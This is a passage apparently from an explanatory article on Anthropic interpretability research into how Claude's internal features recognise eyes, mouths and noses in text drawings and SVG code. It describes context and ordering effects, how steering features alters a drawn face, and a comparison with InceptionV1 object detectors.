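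The entry's activation depended on context. An @ sign activated it when placed below a few characters that suggest a forehead, but not on its own. A small circle in SVG code counted as an eye only after a larger circle for the face. In a drawing of a dog, an entry for mouths was active on the curve of the jowls. When the researchers moved the code for the jowls away from the eyes, the mouth entry responded to the dog's red collar instead.

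They then steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model while it drew a smiley face in SVG. Suppressing an entry associated with saying "smile" produced a frown, and weaker suppression produced a straight mouth. Strengthening an entry for "cat" added ears and whiskers. The researchers had found these entries using plain sentences, so entries that respond to words can also control the shapes in a drawing.

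Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. They are also weaker evidence about learning from text alone than the studies of colour and drawing code, because some of what Claude represents about eyes may come from images. Claude models can process photographs as well as text, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to both.

The eye entry resembles InceptionV1's object detectors in that it needs the right parts in the right arrangement. But InceptionV1's car neuron receives the windows and wheels at the same time, and its response depends on which is above the other. Claude reads the code in order, so a part has to come after whatever gives it its meaning. In one dog drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature was active. Moving the nose's line to after the code for the eyes activated a nose feature, although the nose stayed in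 the same place in the picture.
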